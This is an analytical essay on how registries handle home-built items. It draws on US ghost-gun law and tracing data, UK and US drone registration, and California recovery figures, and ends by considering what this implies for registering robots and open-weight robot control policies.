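# Registration and home-built hardware: evidence from guns, drones, cars and radio, and what it implies for robots

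## What does a registry record, and why is home building a problem for it?

A registry is an official record that links an object, or permission to use one, to an identifiable person. Governments keep registries of cars, aircraft, drones, radio operators and, in many countries, guns. The usual purpose is to let police identify a person from a registration number, for example when a driver leaves the scene of a collision or a drone comes down beside a runway.

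Most registries depend on products being made and sold in the usual way. A factory puts a number on the item, a shop sells it, and the law ties the paperwork to one of those steps. A home-built item is anything a private person makes or completes for personal use, from a kit, loose parts, printed parts or raw material. It may pass through neither a factory nor a shop. Amateurs have built their own radios and aircraft for about a century, so the problem is old. But cheap tools and downloadable designs keep widening the range of things one person can make, and capable robots may be among the next.

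### What the state writes down, and when

A state can record the object, its owner, its operator, and the business that made or sold it, but few systems record all four.

Car registries use object registration, in which every vehicle has its own number and an entry that records the vehicle and its owner. *Federal Law on Registration of Firearms*, a summary by Giffords, an American group that campaigns for stricter gun laws, describes the equivalent for guns, in which each weapon is registered with a full description and its owner's name, registered again whenever it changes owners, and reported to the police if it goes missing.

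Operator registration records the person who uses the equipment, whatever items that person owns. An operator licence adds permission to use a kind of equipment, usually granted by the state after a test, as with drivers and radio amateurs. British drone rules distinguish the user from the person responsible for the drone. The Civil Aviation Authority's *Flyer IDs and Operator IDs* explains that anyone who passes a free online theory test gets a Flyer ID, while the Operator ID belongs to whoever maintains and manages the drone. That is usually the owner, but if the owner is under 18, an adult must take the role. The same Operator ID goes on every drone the person looks after, so all the labels lead to the same name.

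The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) initially registered hobbyists as owners but registered each business drone individually. Under its *Registration and Marking Requirements for Small Unmanned Aircraft* (2015), a hobbyist paid $5 for one number covering a whole fleet, while a business paid $5 for each aircraft. The agency reasoned that businesses posed a greater risk because they would fly more often and sometimes fly several aircraft at once.

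The law also has to set a registration point, the event at which somebody must make an entry. It can be manufacture, sale, first use in public, or transfer to a new owner. In 2015 the FAA had to choose between sale and first flight for drones. Supporters of registration at the checkout argued that many buyers would never register later. The National Retail Federation answered that checkout systems often read a product code, which identifies the type of item but not the individual unit, so cashiers would have to enter serial numbers by hand. Other commenters pointed out that some people build models from purchased or "3D-generated parts", so no drone is ever sold. The FAA settled on registration before the first outdoor flight. Its statute covers the operation of aircraft, and most of its advisory task force thought the FAA had no power to require registration at the point of sale.

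### From serial number to name

The sequence is easy to follow for guns in the United States, because the record is spread along the supply chain. The Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF), the federal agency that licenses gun businesses, keeps a central registry only for machine guns, silencers and a few other classes. For ordinary guns, federal law requires the licensed businesses to keep the records.

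When a licensed factory makes a pistol, it puts a serial number on the frame or receiver, the part that US law treats as the gun itself, and enters the gun in its books. The wholesaler and the shop each log the pistol in and out. The customer fills in Form 4473, the federal transaction record, and the shop runs a background check. According to ATF's proposed rule *Firearm Records Retention Periods* (2026), 128,960 active licensees must keep such records. Under the rules in force when ATF wrote it, licensees keep the records until they go out of business and then send them to the agency. ATF proposes to cut the period to 20 or 30 years.

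Tracing means following an item's number through records to a maker, seller or owner. To trace a pistol they have recovered, police send its details to ATF's National Tracing Center. According to the ATF's *National Tracing Center Fact Sheet* (2025), staff use the markings to identify the maker or importer, then follow the pistol through wholesale and retail to the last known retail purchaser. If the shop has closed, they turn to the stored records of defunct dealers, about 1.3 billion images by June 2025. Nobody can search those images by a person's name, so ATF cannot use the archive to list the guns that a given person has bought.

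A gun trace normally ends at the first retail buyer, because licensees' records do not cover second-hand transfers between private people. That buyer may not be the person the police are after. When a gunman tried to kill Donald Trump in Butler, Pennsylvania, in July 2024, the rifle trace led to its original buyer in a nearby town, and investigators needed further intelligence to identify the shooter.

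Suppose somebody makes the pistol at home. They could use a kit, which is a set of parts, sometimes nearly finished, that the buyer completes. They could also use 3D printing, which builds a part from a digital model, usually layer by layer. The international standard calls this additive manufacturing, and its definition, which the OPC Foundation's *Additive Manufacturing* reproduces, contrasts it with cutting material away or forming it into shape. If the home builder makes the frame too, no licensed manufacturer handles the gun. It has no serial number unless the builder adds one, and there is no wholesaler's log, Form 4473 or background check.

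The ATF's *eTrace Fact Sheet* (2025) defines tracing as following a gun from the point where a licensed manufacturer or importer introduces it into commerce. A wholly home-made pistol has no such point, so it can't be traced this way. The remaining sources of evidence are the builder, the gun, perhaps some receipts for parts, and whatever the builder does with the gun in public. Detectives may still find the builder through a fingerprint or a parts order, but the registry doesn't help them.

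Home building does not always erase the whole record. If someone assembles a pistol at home around a factory-made frame with a serial number, the gun can still be traced because the frame went through a shop. Much therefore depends on which part the law requires to be numbered, and gun kits exploited that choice.

Home building removes the commercial manufacturer and the seller, but there is still a user. A registry that records items at manufacture or sale will therefore almost inevitably miss home-built ones, whereas one that records them at first use in public can still require the builder to register. That requirement relies on the builder to comply. A dealer is used to filling in forms and could lose a licence for failing to do so, while a home builder may not know that the duty exists, or may prefer not to know.

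### Three purposes

Arguments about registries often go wrong because the two sides have different purposes in mind. A registry can help keep items from people whom the law bars from having them, help trace an item after harm, and educate users. The FAA had the last two purposes in mind for drones in 2015, when it wanted to identify owners after an incident and teach a wave of newcomers the safety rules before they flew.

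One form may serve two of these purposes. An ATF proposal published in the Federal Register in May 2026 describes Form 4473 as the means of carrying out both the background check, meant to stop prohibited people from receiving guns, and the record-keeping that crime-gun tracing relies on. The record can help with tracing even when the sale procedure has not kept a gun from someone who later uses it in a crime. In July 2022 a gunman killed seven people at an Independence Day parade in Highland Park, Illinois, and left his rifle behind. According to ATF (2026), an urgent trace identified Robert Crimo III as the original purchaser before investigators knew of him, and police arrested him within hours.

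Registration can educate users even where its other purposes fail, because education requires contact with the user but no information about the object. Since 1 January 2026, British rules have required a Flyer ID for drones weighing 100 grams or more, down from 250. According to the Civil Aviation Authority's *Regulator calls on new and existing drone users to learn new rules*, the change aims to improve knowledge of the safety rules and could affect up to 500,000 flyers. A hobbyist who passes the Flyer ID test and then flies an unlabelled home-made drone has learned the rules, but the regulator still cannot trace the drone.

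Home building therefore weakens the three purposes unequally. It weakens barring people the most, since there is no seller to refuse the sale. It also weakens tracing unless the builder marks and registers the item. Education can be almost unaffected if the builder comes forward, which hobbyists have some reason to do but people planning a crime do not.

### Four tests and some arithmetic

Coverage is the share of the items or users subject to a registry that are actually in it. Most registries have a threshold below which registration is not required. The Civil Aviation Authority's *Getting what you need to fly legally* exempts drones under 100 grams from both IDs, so leaving them unregistered does not lower coverage, whatever harm someone might do with them.

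Accuracy means that the entries are still true. An entry that was correct when it was made becomes misleading if the owner moves house or sells the item to a neighbour. ATF argues that its own older files have this problem because the older a gun is, the more likely it is that somebody has resold it privately.

How useful a number is for tracing depends on how often it leads to a person who helps the inquiry. ATF carried out 614,995 traces in fiscal year 2024 and counted 464,325, about three in four, as successful because they identified a purchaser. Some of the others failed because a dealer had lawfully destroyed records more than 20 years old or a criminal had filed off the number. Identifying a purchaser does not necessarily solve the case, and ATF chose the dramatic successes it publishes to defend its tracing center. The National Air Transportation Association told the FAA in 2015 that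 a drone's registration number helps only if the drone comes down and the number is still legible.

The remaining test is whether people move to unregistered substitutes. A registry might record every factory-made item correctly and still become less useful if the people it most concerns start building their own.

Home building bears on all four, and its effect on coverage is simple to work out. Let q be the home-built share of all items, f the registration rate of factory-made items and h the registration rate of home-built ones. Overall coverage C is then

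C = (1 − q)·f + q·h

In a hypothetical population of 100,000 items, 5% are home-built (q = 5%). Owners have registered 95% of the factory-made items and 10% of the home-built ones. The registry then holds 90,250 factory-made items and 500 home-built ones, so its coverage is about 91%, which would satisfy most administrators.

But police do not trace a random sample of items. Suppose that people misuse 1% of factory-made items and 5% of home-built ones. Then 950 factory-made items and 250 home-built ones are misused, so home-built items make up about 21% of misused items. In general, if misuse is m times as common among home-built items, their share of misused items is m·q / (1 − q + m·q). The registry has entries for about 903 of the misused factory-made items and 25 of the misused home-built ones, which is about 77% of the 1,200 misused items. Home-built items make up more than four-fifths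 of the misused items with no entry, although they are only a twentieth of the stock.

Changes in the home-built figures affect coverage among misused items much more than overall coverage, which can stay high even when many misused items are unregistered. If 60% of home builders registered and nothing else changed, overall coverage would rise from 91% to 93%, but coverage among misused items would rise from 77% to about 88%. If registration drove more people to build their own and the home-built share doubled to 10%, overall coverage would fall to about 87%, and coverage among misused items to about 65%.

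The calculation assumes that registered and unregistered items of the same kind are equally likely to be misused. People who intend harm are presumably less likely to register, so the registry's true coverage of misused items would be even lower. Nobody has a list of unregistered home-built items, so analysts often have to rely on what the police recover. Recoveries show the home-built share of misused items (21% in the example) but give little information about the home-built share of all items (5%).

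### Robots

Dual-use hardware has ordinary uses but can also be used to cause harm. Export-control law uses the term more narrowly, for goods with both civil and military uses. Robot parts such as motors, cameras and small computers are dual-use in the broad sense, which is one reason registering parts rather than finished machines quickly becomes unwieldy.

Embodied AI is AI that senses and acts through a physical body such as a robot arm, a vehicle or a humanoid. Definitions differ on which machines qualify. *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag* (Liu, 2026) includes industrial robots among its examples. *Embodied AI* (Perlo, Robey and colleagues, 2025) places the category where classical robots overlap with AI agents, which excludes the many factory arms with little or no autonomy. It also concedes that the term is partly a marketing device. A registry would have to pick one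 definition, because the choice determines which machines count towards coverage. Liu raises the same issue about reporting by companies that deploy robots. A government can respond quickly to the deployments it knows about and still lag badly if the reports cover only a small share of all deployments.

A control policy is the software, usually a trained neural network, that turns a robot's sensor readings into movements. Some developers publish policies with open weights, meaning that anyone may download the trained model's parameters and run them. *LeRobot* (2026), a paper on an open-source library for robot learning, includes a short example script that names the cameras, the robot and a pretrained policy called pi0, takes a task in ordinary language, and streams the policy's actions to the robot. The user does not have to train a model or buy the software from a seller who might keep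 a record of the sale.

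## How did gun kits fall outside the records, and how did the law respond?

American gun records are tied to one component, the frame or receiver. A pistol has dozens of parts, and lawmakers have to decide which of them counts as the gun. Under the Federal Firearms Act of 1938, any part of a gun was legally a firearm. The Gun Control Act of 1968 replaced that law, and its definition covers complete weapons, silencers and destructive devices such as grenades, but no ordinary part except the frame or receiver. Shops can therefore sell barrels, triggers, stocks and magazines without the paperwork that federal law requires for a gun.

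### The part that counts as the gun

Congress passed the 1968 act shortly after the assassinations of Martin Luther King and Robert Kennedy. Before then, as Justice Neil Gorsuch recounts in *Bondi v. VanDerStok* (2025), the U.S. Supreme Court's main ruling on gun kits, criminals could avoid state laws on shop sales by buying largely untraceable guns by post. The act therefore required anyone in the business of making, importing or selling firearms to hold a federal licence, which came with duties to number guns, keep records and run background checks.

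All these duties depend on the definition of "firearm", which covers any weapon that fires a projectile by means of an explosive, is designed to do so, or "may readily be converted" to do so. It also covers "the frame or receiver of any such weapon", so a bare frame needs a serial number and its buyer needs a background check, just as with a finished pistol. Some hobbyists build their guns around a numbered frame or receiver. *The Ghost Gun Rule Survived the Supreme Court* (2026), an article on the enthusiasts' site CAT Outdoors, puts the price of a bare numbered receiver for an AR-15 rifle at about $40 through a licensed dealer.

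ATF cannot turn the dealers' records into a general list of who owns which guns, because the Firearm Owners' Protection Act of 1986 bars it from issuing rules that create a registry of guns, owners or sales.

The exception is ATF's registry of machine guns, silencers and a few other classes, which is based on the National Firearms Act of 1934. The act's duty to register relied on Congress's power to tax, and in 2025 Congress cut the taxes on silencers and certain guns to zero. On 5 August 2026 a federal judge in Texas held that, without the tax, the duty to register those items exceeded that power, according to *Wiley Secures Major Victory in Constitutional Challenge to Firearms Regulatory Statute* (2026), a press release from the winning side's law firm. OPB's *Part of a key firearms law lapsed following a federal court decision* (2026) reported that the ruling applies in more than a dozen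 states and that the Justice Department did not file an emergency appeal in the week allowed.

### Selling almost a frame

The kit trade relied on two limits in the 1968 act, which the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Upholds ATF "Ghost Gun" Regulation in Bondi v. VanDerStok* (2025) describes. The duty to mark guns with serial numbers applies to licensed businesses, so a private person who makes a gun for personal use need not number it. The duty also covers only items that meet the definition of a firearm, so companies that sold unfinished frames took the view that they needed no licence and did not have to run background checks on buyers. On that view, neither the seller nor the buyer had to keep a record.

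Sellers called such products "80%" frames and receivers, although the act contains no percentages. ATF decided case by case, classifying some unfinished frames as firearms and others not. A manufacturer could send in a sample, and ATF staff would compare it with a finished gun of the same type and reply with a classification. Before 2022 they considered only the object itself and ignored any templates or tools that came with it. A company could therefore sell a frame just unfinished enough to avoid being classified as a firearm, together with the tools and templates that made it easy to finish. The gun-control group Everytown describes the online seller Polymer80, for years the largest in the market, as a single source for kits, parts and guides.

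Many gun kit customers were hobbyists who enjoyed assembling guns, but Giffords points to documented sales to children and to people whose criminal records barred them from having guns. It adds that traffickers became major customers because the kits were sold without background checks or sale records. Police submitted roughly twelve times as many ghost guns for tracing in 2021 as in 2017, and government lawyers told the Supreme Court that attempts to trace them were "almost entirely futile".

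### What the 2022 rule changed

ATF cannot amend the 1968 act, so it reinterpreted the act's terms. Its Final Rule 2021R-05F, published in April 2022, extended the definition of "firearm" to cover a kit of weapon parts if the kit is designed to become a working gun or if someone can readily turn it into one. The rule applied much the same test to a partially complete, disassembled or non-working frame or receiver. Companies selling these products now had to get a licence, mark the products with serial numbers, keep sales records and run background checks.

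Much depends on "readily". As the Congressional Research Service reports, the rule defines it as "fairly or reasonably efficient, quick, and easy", though not necessarily the quickest or easiest way possible. ATF staff weigh eight factors:

- time
- ease
- expertise
- equipment
- availability of parts
- expense
- scope of the work
- feasibility

Officials may also consider the tools, instructions and marketing materials that the seller supplies with a frame. The rule cancelled the old letters that had treated unfinished frames as unregulated. It does not cover raw material, such as an unformed block of metal, until the material is "clearly identifiable" as an unfinished part of a weapon.

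The rule also requires licensed dealers who take an unnumbered home-made gun into stock to mark it within seven days, or before passing it on if that is sooner, and to record it in their books. If someone builds a pistol in 2023 and sells it to a gun shop in 2026, it first enters the records in 2026, and it can be traced back only to the person who sold it to the shop.

The federal rule does not cover a gun that someone makes for personal use and never passes to a dealer. The maker does not have to put a serial number on it, file a form or notify the federal government. TechSpot's *Judge says ATF cannot decide when a piece of 3D-printed plastic legally* (2026) cites ATF guidance that people may still make detectable guns for themselves, with a 3D printer or other tools, and generally need not number them unless they manufacture guns as a business. Some states have stricter requirements. The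 federal rule moved registration earlier in manufacture, from the finished frame to the nearly finished one, but it still relies on a seller, and a person who starts from raw plastic deals with no one the rule covers.

### *Bondi v. VanDerStok*

Kit makers, home gunsmiths and others sued before the rule took effect. In 2023 Reed O'Connor, a federal district judge in Fort Worth, Texas, struck down the rule. The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, largely agreed. It held that the 1968 act did not cover kits or unfinished frames, no matter how complete they were.

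That sweeping position was easier for the government to attack. The case was a facial challenge, which attacks a rule as a whole instead of its use against a particular product. Government lawyers argued that the challengers therefore had to show that the rule conflicts with the statute on its face, and that a few invalid applications were not enough. The challengers' briefs did not dispute this standard, so the majority assumed it was correct. ATF could then win by showing that the act covers at least some kits and some unfinished frames. On 26 March 2025 the Supreme Court ruled by seven votes to two that the act covers some of both.

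Gorsuch, writing for the majority, used the example of a Polymer80 kit sold as "Buy Build Shoot", which contained every component of a semi-automatic pistol. In an ATF test, someone who had never seen the kit built a gun from it in 21 minutes with common tools. The kit counted as a firearm only if it was a "weapon" and was at least readily convertible into something that shoots.

Gorsuch began with ordinary speech to decide whether a kit was a weapon. People often use the name of a manufactured thing, which linguists call an artifact noun, for an unfinished version when its purpose is obvious. A novelist may call a draft her novel, and people call an IKEA table a table while it is still in the box. The statute supported the same reading because it listed starter guns as weapons, and a starter gun normally fires blanks and needs work before it can fire a bullet.

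Gorsuch also used the starter gun to judge what counts as "readily". An appeals court had earlier found that a person with no special knowledge could convert one in less than an hour. Gorsuch reasoned that if Congress considered that quick enough, a kit that takes no more time, skill or equipment must also qualify.

Unfinished frames were a harder question, because the clause on frames has no "readily converted" wording. Gorsuch again relied on artifact nouns. He also cited another part of the act, which requires a serial number on the "frame or receiver" of items such as silencers, which have no frame in the usual sense. He added that ATF had treated some unfinished frames as firearms for decades, and that the challengers' own lawyer had no "quarrel" with that practice, a concession he thought nearly settled the matter.

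The majority left the outer limit to later cases. Gorsuch compared the problem to removing grains from a heap of sand until no heap is left. At some point a kit is so incomplete, or takes so much work to assemble, that nobody could fairly call it a weapon. He also left open how much weight ATF may give to tools and instructions.

Clarence Thomas and Samuel Alito each dissented. Thomas argued that something a person must convert into a frame is not yet a frame. Congress had added broadening language to every other item in the definition but not to frames, and courts normally presume that such an omission is deliberate. ATF had made the same argument to a New York court in January 2021. Thomas also reproduced ATF pictures of two unfinished receivers in the same condition. One was legally a firearm only because it came with a template and drill bits.

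He also warned about the AR-15, the most popular rifle in America. Federal law on machine guns also covers their frames and receivers, and an AR-15 is fairly easy to convert to automatic fire. If the law treats an object as what somebody could turn it into, he argued, millions of AR-15 owners might possess machine guns. The majority answered that the government disclaimed that reading and that the two statutes differ in wording and purpose.

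Both dissenters objected to the test for a facial challenge. Thomas wrote that if an agency's definition survives whenever the statute covers one of the things it includes, it is hard to see how any definition could fail. Alito thought the parties had never seriously litigated the point and suggested asking them for more briefing.

The majority's reasoning is stronger for complete kits than for frames sold alone. The act expressly covers weapons that someone can readily convert to fire, and a box holding an entire pistol fits that description fairly easily. The definition has no such wording for frames, so Gorsuch relied on ordinary usage and the challengers' concession to cover unfinished ones.

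Brett Kavanaugh joined the majority but worried about people who misjudge whether the law covers a kit. To convict someone of breaking the licensing, record-keeping or marking rules, prosecutors must prove that the person knew the conduct was unlawful. For a missed background check, they need only prove that the person knew the facts, so a seller who honestly believed that a kit was not a firearm could be guilty. Government lawyers said they would probably not bring such a case. Sonia Sotomayor saw little problem, since a manufacturer in doubt can ask ATF to classify its product.

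### The rule under a new administration

Donald Trump ordered a review of his predecessor's gun rules in February 2025, and gun owners expected this one to be repealed. On 2 April 2026 the parties told O'Connor in a *Joint Status Report* (2026) that ATF planned to amend it. About a week later the plaintiffs' lawyers learned that no new rule was coming, according to the gun-news site AmmoLand. ATF gave no public explanation. AmmoLand's unnamed sources attributed the decision to the legal and political trouble a rewrite would cause after the government's Supreme Court win.

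Most of the plaintiffs had asked to keep the case on hold while ATF worked on amending the rule. Defense Distributed, a company known for 3D-printed guns, and the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group, wanted to go ahead with constitutional arguments that the Supreme Court had not considered. On 17 August 2026 O'Connor ruled for them. Reuters' *Biden-era 'ghost guns' restrictions are unconstitutional, US judge rules* (2026) reported that he found the rule's definitions violated the Second Amendment right to keep and bear arms and were too vague to satisfy the Fifth Amendment's guarantee of due process.

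O'Connor found the rule unconstitutionally vague mainly because of its eight factors, as Josh C explains in *Federal Judge Rules Biden-Era 'Ghost Gun' Rule Unconstitutional*. The list is open-ended and has no threshold, so he thought that applying it came down to "guesswork and intuition". He had the same complaint about "clearly identifiable", which leaves the legal status of a part uncertain at every stage between a block of metal and a finished gun. His reasoning is strongest for products in that middle range. It is much weaker for a kit like Buy Build Shoot, which the Supreme Court had no trouble classifying as a firearm, although ATF's power to require a licence there rests on the same open-ended wording.

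O'Connor applied the Second Amendment test from *New York State Rifle & Pistol Association v. Bruen*, a 2022 Supreme Court decision. If the Amendment's text covers what a person wants to do, the government must show that its restriction fits the country's historical tradition of gun regulation. The government did not appear to dispute that the text covers making and repairing guns. Its lawyers cited colonial laws on gun barrel safety tests and gunpowder storage as evidence of such a tradition. O'Connor replied that those laws guarded against explosions and faulty products, whereas ATF wants to trace guns and keep them from people barred from having them. The plaintiffs lost their three other claims, which concerned administrative law.

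His injunction protects Defense Distributed, the foundation, and the foundation's current and future members, and only for Defense Distributed's M1911 80% frames, G80 build kit, unfinished receiver and grip module. The rule still applies to everyone else, and to members who buy another company's kit. State gun laws are unchanged, according to All3DP's *What This Week's Texas Ruling Means for New York's 3D Printer Gun Blocking Law*.

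O'Connor entered final judgment on 18 August, and the government normally has 60 days to appeal. Everytown's legal arm called the decision "egregiously wrong" and said it expected a prompt appeal, while Gun Owners of America, a gun-rights group, urged the department not to appeal. No report of an appeal or a stay had surfaced by early December 2026. Reporters can easily miss a notice of appeal because it is a short filing, but the court docket would show whether one was filed.

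### Is home gunmaking a protected tradition?

Supporters of the ruling point out that Americans made their own guns before and after independence, a practice O'Connor called "foundational to establishing our Nation". NRA-ILA's *SCOTUS Statutory Ruling Not the Final Word on Biden-Era "Frame or Receiver" Rule* (2026), from the lobbying arm of the National Rifle Association, notes that O'Connor's opinion cites the group's director of litigation, Joseph Greenlee, who wrote a paper on the tradition of self-made arms. In this view, a right to make a gun means little if the government can obstruct the supply of parts. The rule also burdens hobbyists and small firms who mean no harm and cannot tell which piece of metal might make them criminals. Some critics of the rule add that serial numbers matter less to investigations than ATF claims.

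Supporters of the rule reply that it doesn't stop anyone from building a gun. It makes kit sellers do what every gun shop already does, and a buyer who passes the check can still build the gun at home. Giffords argues that without the rule, people barred from having guns can get untraceable ones without a check. Supporters can also question how far the history of home gunmaking applies to kits. A colonial gunmaker hammered a barrel out of iron and carved the stock by hand, while a kit pistol can take 21 minutes to build. Even in 1968, according to ATF, the equipment needed to make guns reliably was too expensive for most individuals. The historian Brian DeLay argues in *The Myth of Continuity in American Gun Culture* that ghost guns are one of the "dramatic technological changes" for which *Bruen* leaves room, and that laws regulating them should survive.

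Greenlee and Giffords are advocates on opposite sides of this dispute, but they disagree less about the eighteenth century than about what the rule regulates. If it restricts gunmaking, the government has to find a tradition of such restrictions, and colonial gunpowder laws are a poor match. If it regulates sales, the natural comparison is the long-standing checks on gun buyers. Courts elsewhere in the country have split on whether the Second Amendment covers making guns and on whether modern limits fit the historical record.

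Even a rule about sales is now harder to defend in the Fifth Circuit, which would hear any appeal from O'Connor. In *United States v. Deare*, decided on 19 November 2026, the court held that the Second Amendment's text covers selling guns. A jury had convicted Jeremiah Deare of conspiring to deal in guns without a federal licence, and he argued that the licensing and record-keeping requirements were unconstitutional. The judges sent his challenge back to the trial court without deciding whether those requirements fit the historical tradition of gun regulation. Judge James Ho compared gun dealers to booksellers, whom the First Amendment protects although its text does not mention them. The dissenting judge thought the right to keep and bear arms did not extend to sellers. If Deare's argument eventually succeeded, whether a kit counts as a firearm would hardly matter for tracing, because dealers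 would no longer have to keep the records police use to find the first buyer of a factory-made pistol.

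## Did serial-number rules for gun kits work?

The federal rule of 2022 requires companies that sell gun kits to put a serial number on each kit and run a background check before handing it over. Since July 2018, California has also required people who build their own guns to ask the state for a serial number. California's rule therefore relies on the cooperation of everyone who builds a gun, while the federal rule relies on kit sellers.

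Most of the evidence comes from guns that police recover. There is also one national survey of gun owners, and California has counted applications for serial numbers.

The US government calls a gun made by anyone other than a licensed manufacturer a privately made firearm. Some of these guns have serial numbers, and those that don't are called ghost guns.

### What the federal counts measure

American police reported 1,629 suspected privately made firearms to ATF in 2017 and 27,490 in 2023, according to ATF's *Privately Made Firearms*, part of a federal study of gun trafficking. They reported 92,702 over the seven years. The annual count grew very fast until 2022, but rose by less than 1% in 2023.

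ATF files these reports as "traces", but most home-made guns have no serial number to follow, so ATF only logs that police found one. The count therefore depends on officers recognising home-made guns, and many kit pistols look like a Glock or a SIG Sauer. The country has about 18,000 police agencies, and ATF has been training their officers to spot such guns. ATF attributes the rise in reports to both more home-made guns and greater police awareness, but doesn't estimate how much each contributed. It also thinks police hold many more home-made guns that they have never reported.

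ATF's *Protecting America from Trafficked Firearms* warns that traced guns are not a random sample of those used in crime, because police can submit a gun for any investigative reason and practice differs between agencies. About 6% of the 92,702 guns had a recorded link to homicides, attempted homicides or other violent offences, and far more came from cases of illegal possession.

The federal count also includes conversion devices, which most people would not call guns. These small parts make a semi-automatic gun fire automatically, and federal law treats each one as a machine gun even when it is not attached to a gun. Police reported 2,924 of them in 2022 and 5,816 in 2023, and ATF counts them all as privately made firearms. In North Dakota, the total count of privately made firearms rose from 17 in the five years to 2021 to 998 in the next two years, and nearly all of the 998 were conversion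 devices.

Without the devices, the national count falls from about 24,300 in 2022 to about 21,700 in 2023, a drop of 11%. The subtraction is rough because ATF's categories overlap and some devices may have been attached to home-made pistols. Still, the count of home-made guns themselves probably fell in 2023, even though the total looks flat.

### California's figures

California's figures are more useful because state law requires state and local police to report every crime gun they recover. The state also keeps its own record of gun sales, which dealers report electronically. The California Department of Justice's *Crime Guns, Inspections, and Handguns in California* (2026) shows ghost gun recoveries rising from 1,593 in 2019 to 10,969 in 2021, then falling 37% to 6,940 in 2025. Recoveries of all guns without serial numbers, including antiques and guns with filed-off numbers, fell by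 33%.

The table sets these figures beside ATF's national count of privately made firearms.

| Year | Whole US, privately made firearms (ATF) | California, ghost guns | California, crime guns with serial numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 1,629 | 344 | 44,145 |
| 2018 | 2,648 | 695 | 43,141 |
| 2019 | 5,926 | 1,593 | 42,822 |
| 2020 | 8,504 | 5,579 | 44,271 |
| 2021 | 19,273 | 10,969 | 47,221 |
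| 2022 | 27,232 | 10,194 | 46,752 |
| 2023 | 27,490 | 8,471 | 46,978 |
| 2024 | n/a | 8,345 | 47,617 |
| 2025 | n/a | 6,940 | 46,288 |

Some of these numbers will change, because police forces file late and the state revises its files. *California's Fight Against the Ghost Gun Crisis* (2024), an earlier report from the same department's Office of Gun Violence Prevention, listed 1,572 ghost guns for 2019 and 10,877 for 2021. Those figures have since changed only slightly, but the newest year's can change much more. KEYT's *California Department of Justice releases latest gun tracing report* (2025) reported about 9,249 guns without serial numbers for 2024, when the state first published that year's figures. A year later the figure for 2024 was 10,208. If the 2025 count rises by the same proportion, the fall in guns without serial numbers since 2021 will still be large, at about 26% instead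 of 33%, but the drop between 2024 and 2025 will nearly vanish.

"Crime gun" is also a broad term that includes any gun someone possesses illegally, and since January 2019 it has generally been illegal in California to own a home-made gun without applying for a serial number. Laqueur, McCort and colleagues (2023) point out in *Trends and Sources of Crime Guns in California* that part of the surge may reflect police enforcing that law. They estimated that home-made guns made up about 20% of all crime guns in 2021 but 13% of those recovered in violent crimes. Enforcement can't explain the whole rise, since home-made guns had been very rare in violent crimes a few years earlier.

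Arrests for owning an unnumbered gun rose from 271 in 2021 to 643 in 2023, while recoveries fell. More enforcement would increase recoveries, so it cannot explain the fall.

Ghost gun seizures also fell in a separate state programme. California searches its records for people who bought guns legally and later lost the right to own them, and agents collect the guns. In 2022 they took 54 ghost guns among nearly 1,500 weapons, according to KPBS's *California AG* (2023). In the programme's 2025 report, the California Department of Justice counted 10 among 1,437. These numbers are small, but they come from one agency doing the same job each year.

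Ghost guns are also only part of California's tracing problem. Of the 46,288 numbered crime guns recovered in 2025, the state could not match 28,945 (62.5%) to an earlier transaction, about four times the number of ghost guns that year. Requiring a serial number on every kit would not help trace these guns, which already have numbers. Many came from other states. Of the California crime guns that ATF could link to a dealer in 2023, 46% came from a dealer outside the state. Others were rifles and shotguns sold before 2014, when California could not keep records of those sales, and some failed to match because a police officer and a dealer had entered different calibres.

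### Why did recoveries fall?

California's law restricting ghost guns and their parts took effect on 30 June 2022, and the federal rule followed on 24 August. State and local governments had already sued kit companies, and the pandemic-era wave of gun violence was receding. Quarterly recoveries of ghost guns in the state peaked in mid-2021, were still close to the peak in spring 2022, and fell most between the third and fourth quarters of 2022, just after both sets of rules began. This timing is consistent with the rules having had an effect, but the state law's effect can't be distinguished from the federal rule's.

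Less crime or less policing is unlikely to be the main reason police recovered fewer ghost guns. The California Office of Gun Violence Prevention's *A Strategic Plan to Sustain California's Record Progress Against Gun Violence* (2026) reports that the state's firearm homicide rate fell 35% over the three years to 2024, and gun violence fell across the country too. But if either were the main reason, police should also have recovered far fewer guns with serial numbers. Those recoveries fell by only 2% between 2021 and 2025, so the drop in ghost gun recoveries had a cause specific to ghost guns.

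The pandemic is harder to rule out as an explanation. Californians bought 666,168 handguns through dealers in 2020, three times as many as in 2010, and kit sales may have boomed for the same reasons. If so, they would have fallen somewhat even without a new rule.

The supply of kits was also unusually concentrated. De Biasi, Braga and colleagues (2024), in *Ghost guns and crime*, examined 3,147 home-made guns that police in Los Angeles and San Diego recovered in 2020 and 2021. Polymer80 products made up 84% of the sample, and Polymer80 nine-millimetre pistols alone made up 68%. Most of the rest had no known maker. When the researchers sorted the guns by type, maker, calibre and city, only 16 of the 336 possible combinations contained ten guns or more.

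Rifles and shotguns made up 14% of the home-made guns recovered in San Diego and 6% of those in Los Angeles, and San Diego police more often found home-made guns in drug cases. De Biasi and colleagues suggest that smuggling across the Mexican border may be the reason. They also found that larger-calibre pistols turned up more often in violent crimes, although one of their most striking results rests on five guns out of 17. Police recovered all 3,147 guns before the federal rule, so the study cannot test whether the rule worked, but it does show how much of the supply a regulator could reach through one company.

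Polymer80 had effectively shut down by 2024, according to The Trace, a news site that covers gun violence. The Trace attributes this to lawsuits and to the federal rule, which had ruined much of the company's market. Because both made it harder to sell unnumbered kits, separating their effects would require sales figures from before and after each lawsuit.

David Pucino, a lawyer at Giffords, draws a stronger conclusion from the collapse in sales. He told The Trace that sales would not have dropped so far if a large share of customers had simply enjoyed finishing a gun themselves, since legal owners can still buy kits under the rule. He infers that the customers did not want to comply with gun laws, in significant part because they were traffickers. His point about hobbyists is good, but his inference about motives is more doubtful, because some buyers object on principle to leaving a record,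 and a company that is losing lawsuits may stop selling kits even if its customers still want them.

Evidence from other states gives some support to the federal rule. ATF lists 17 states, plus Washington, D.C., that regulate privately made firearms in some way, and Pennsylvania is not among them. Yet police recoveries of ghost guns in Philadelphia fell from 575 in 2022 to 526 in 2023, and recoveries in Pittsburgh fell from 54 to 21. In New York City, where state law restricts ghost guns, recoveries fell from 436 to 400, a drop similar to Philadelphia's. The Pittsburgh figures come from a brief in which 20 cities urged the Supreme Court to uphold the rule, so the cities had a reason to choose encouraging numbers. Several other police departments told The Trace that they do not track ghost guns at all.

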